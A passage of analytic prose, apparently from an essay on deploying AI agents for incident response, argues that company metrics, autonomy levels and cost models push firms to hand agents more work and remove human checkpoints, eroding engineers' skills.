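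The measures that companies use also favor giving more work to agents. Azure gives its agents authority over a kind of incident based on their success rate, their speed, and how often they act unnecessarily, have to undo a repair, or are overruled. These measures are sensible tests of an agent, but they don't cover whether engineers can still do the work. So agents take over each kind of incident once they are good enough at it, which follows the leftover principle but adds a safety check.

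Advice is vulnerable for the same reason. In Malik's scheme, it is the lowest of five levels of autonomy, and agents that do well move up. Once engineers accept nearly all of an agent's suggestions, a manager will question paying someone to accept them. In the model by Demirer and colleagues, every point at which a person does or checks something is a separate task with its own cost, so a company always has a reason to remove such points.

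Designing the human role first is also slow. If an assessment takes a year, as it did in Slovenia, the company will have replaced its agent with a more capable one before it is finished. Engineers may not object to losing the routine work. The developers in *To Copilot and Beyond* wanted AI to take over sorting through alerts and maintaining the systems that build and release software, so a manager who asked them to keep a tenth of this work for practice would have to explain why.
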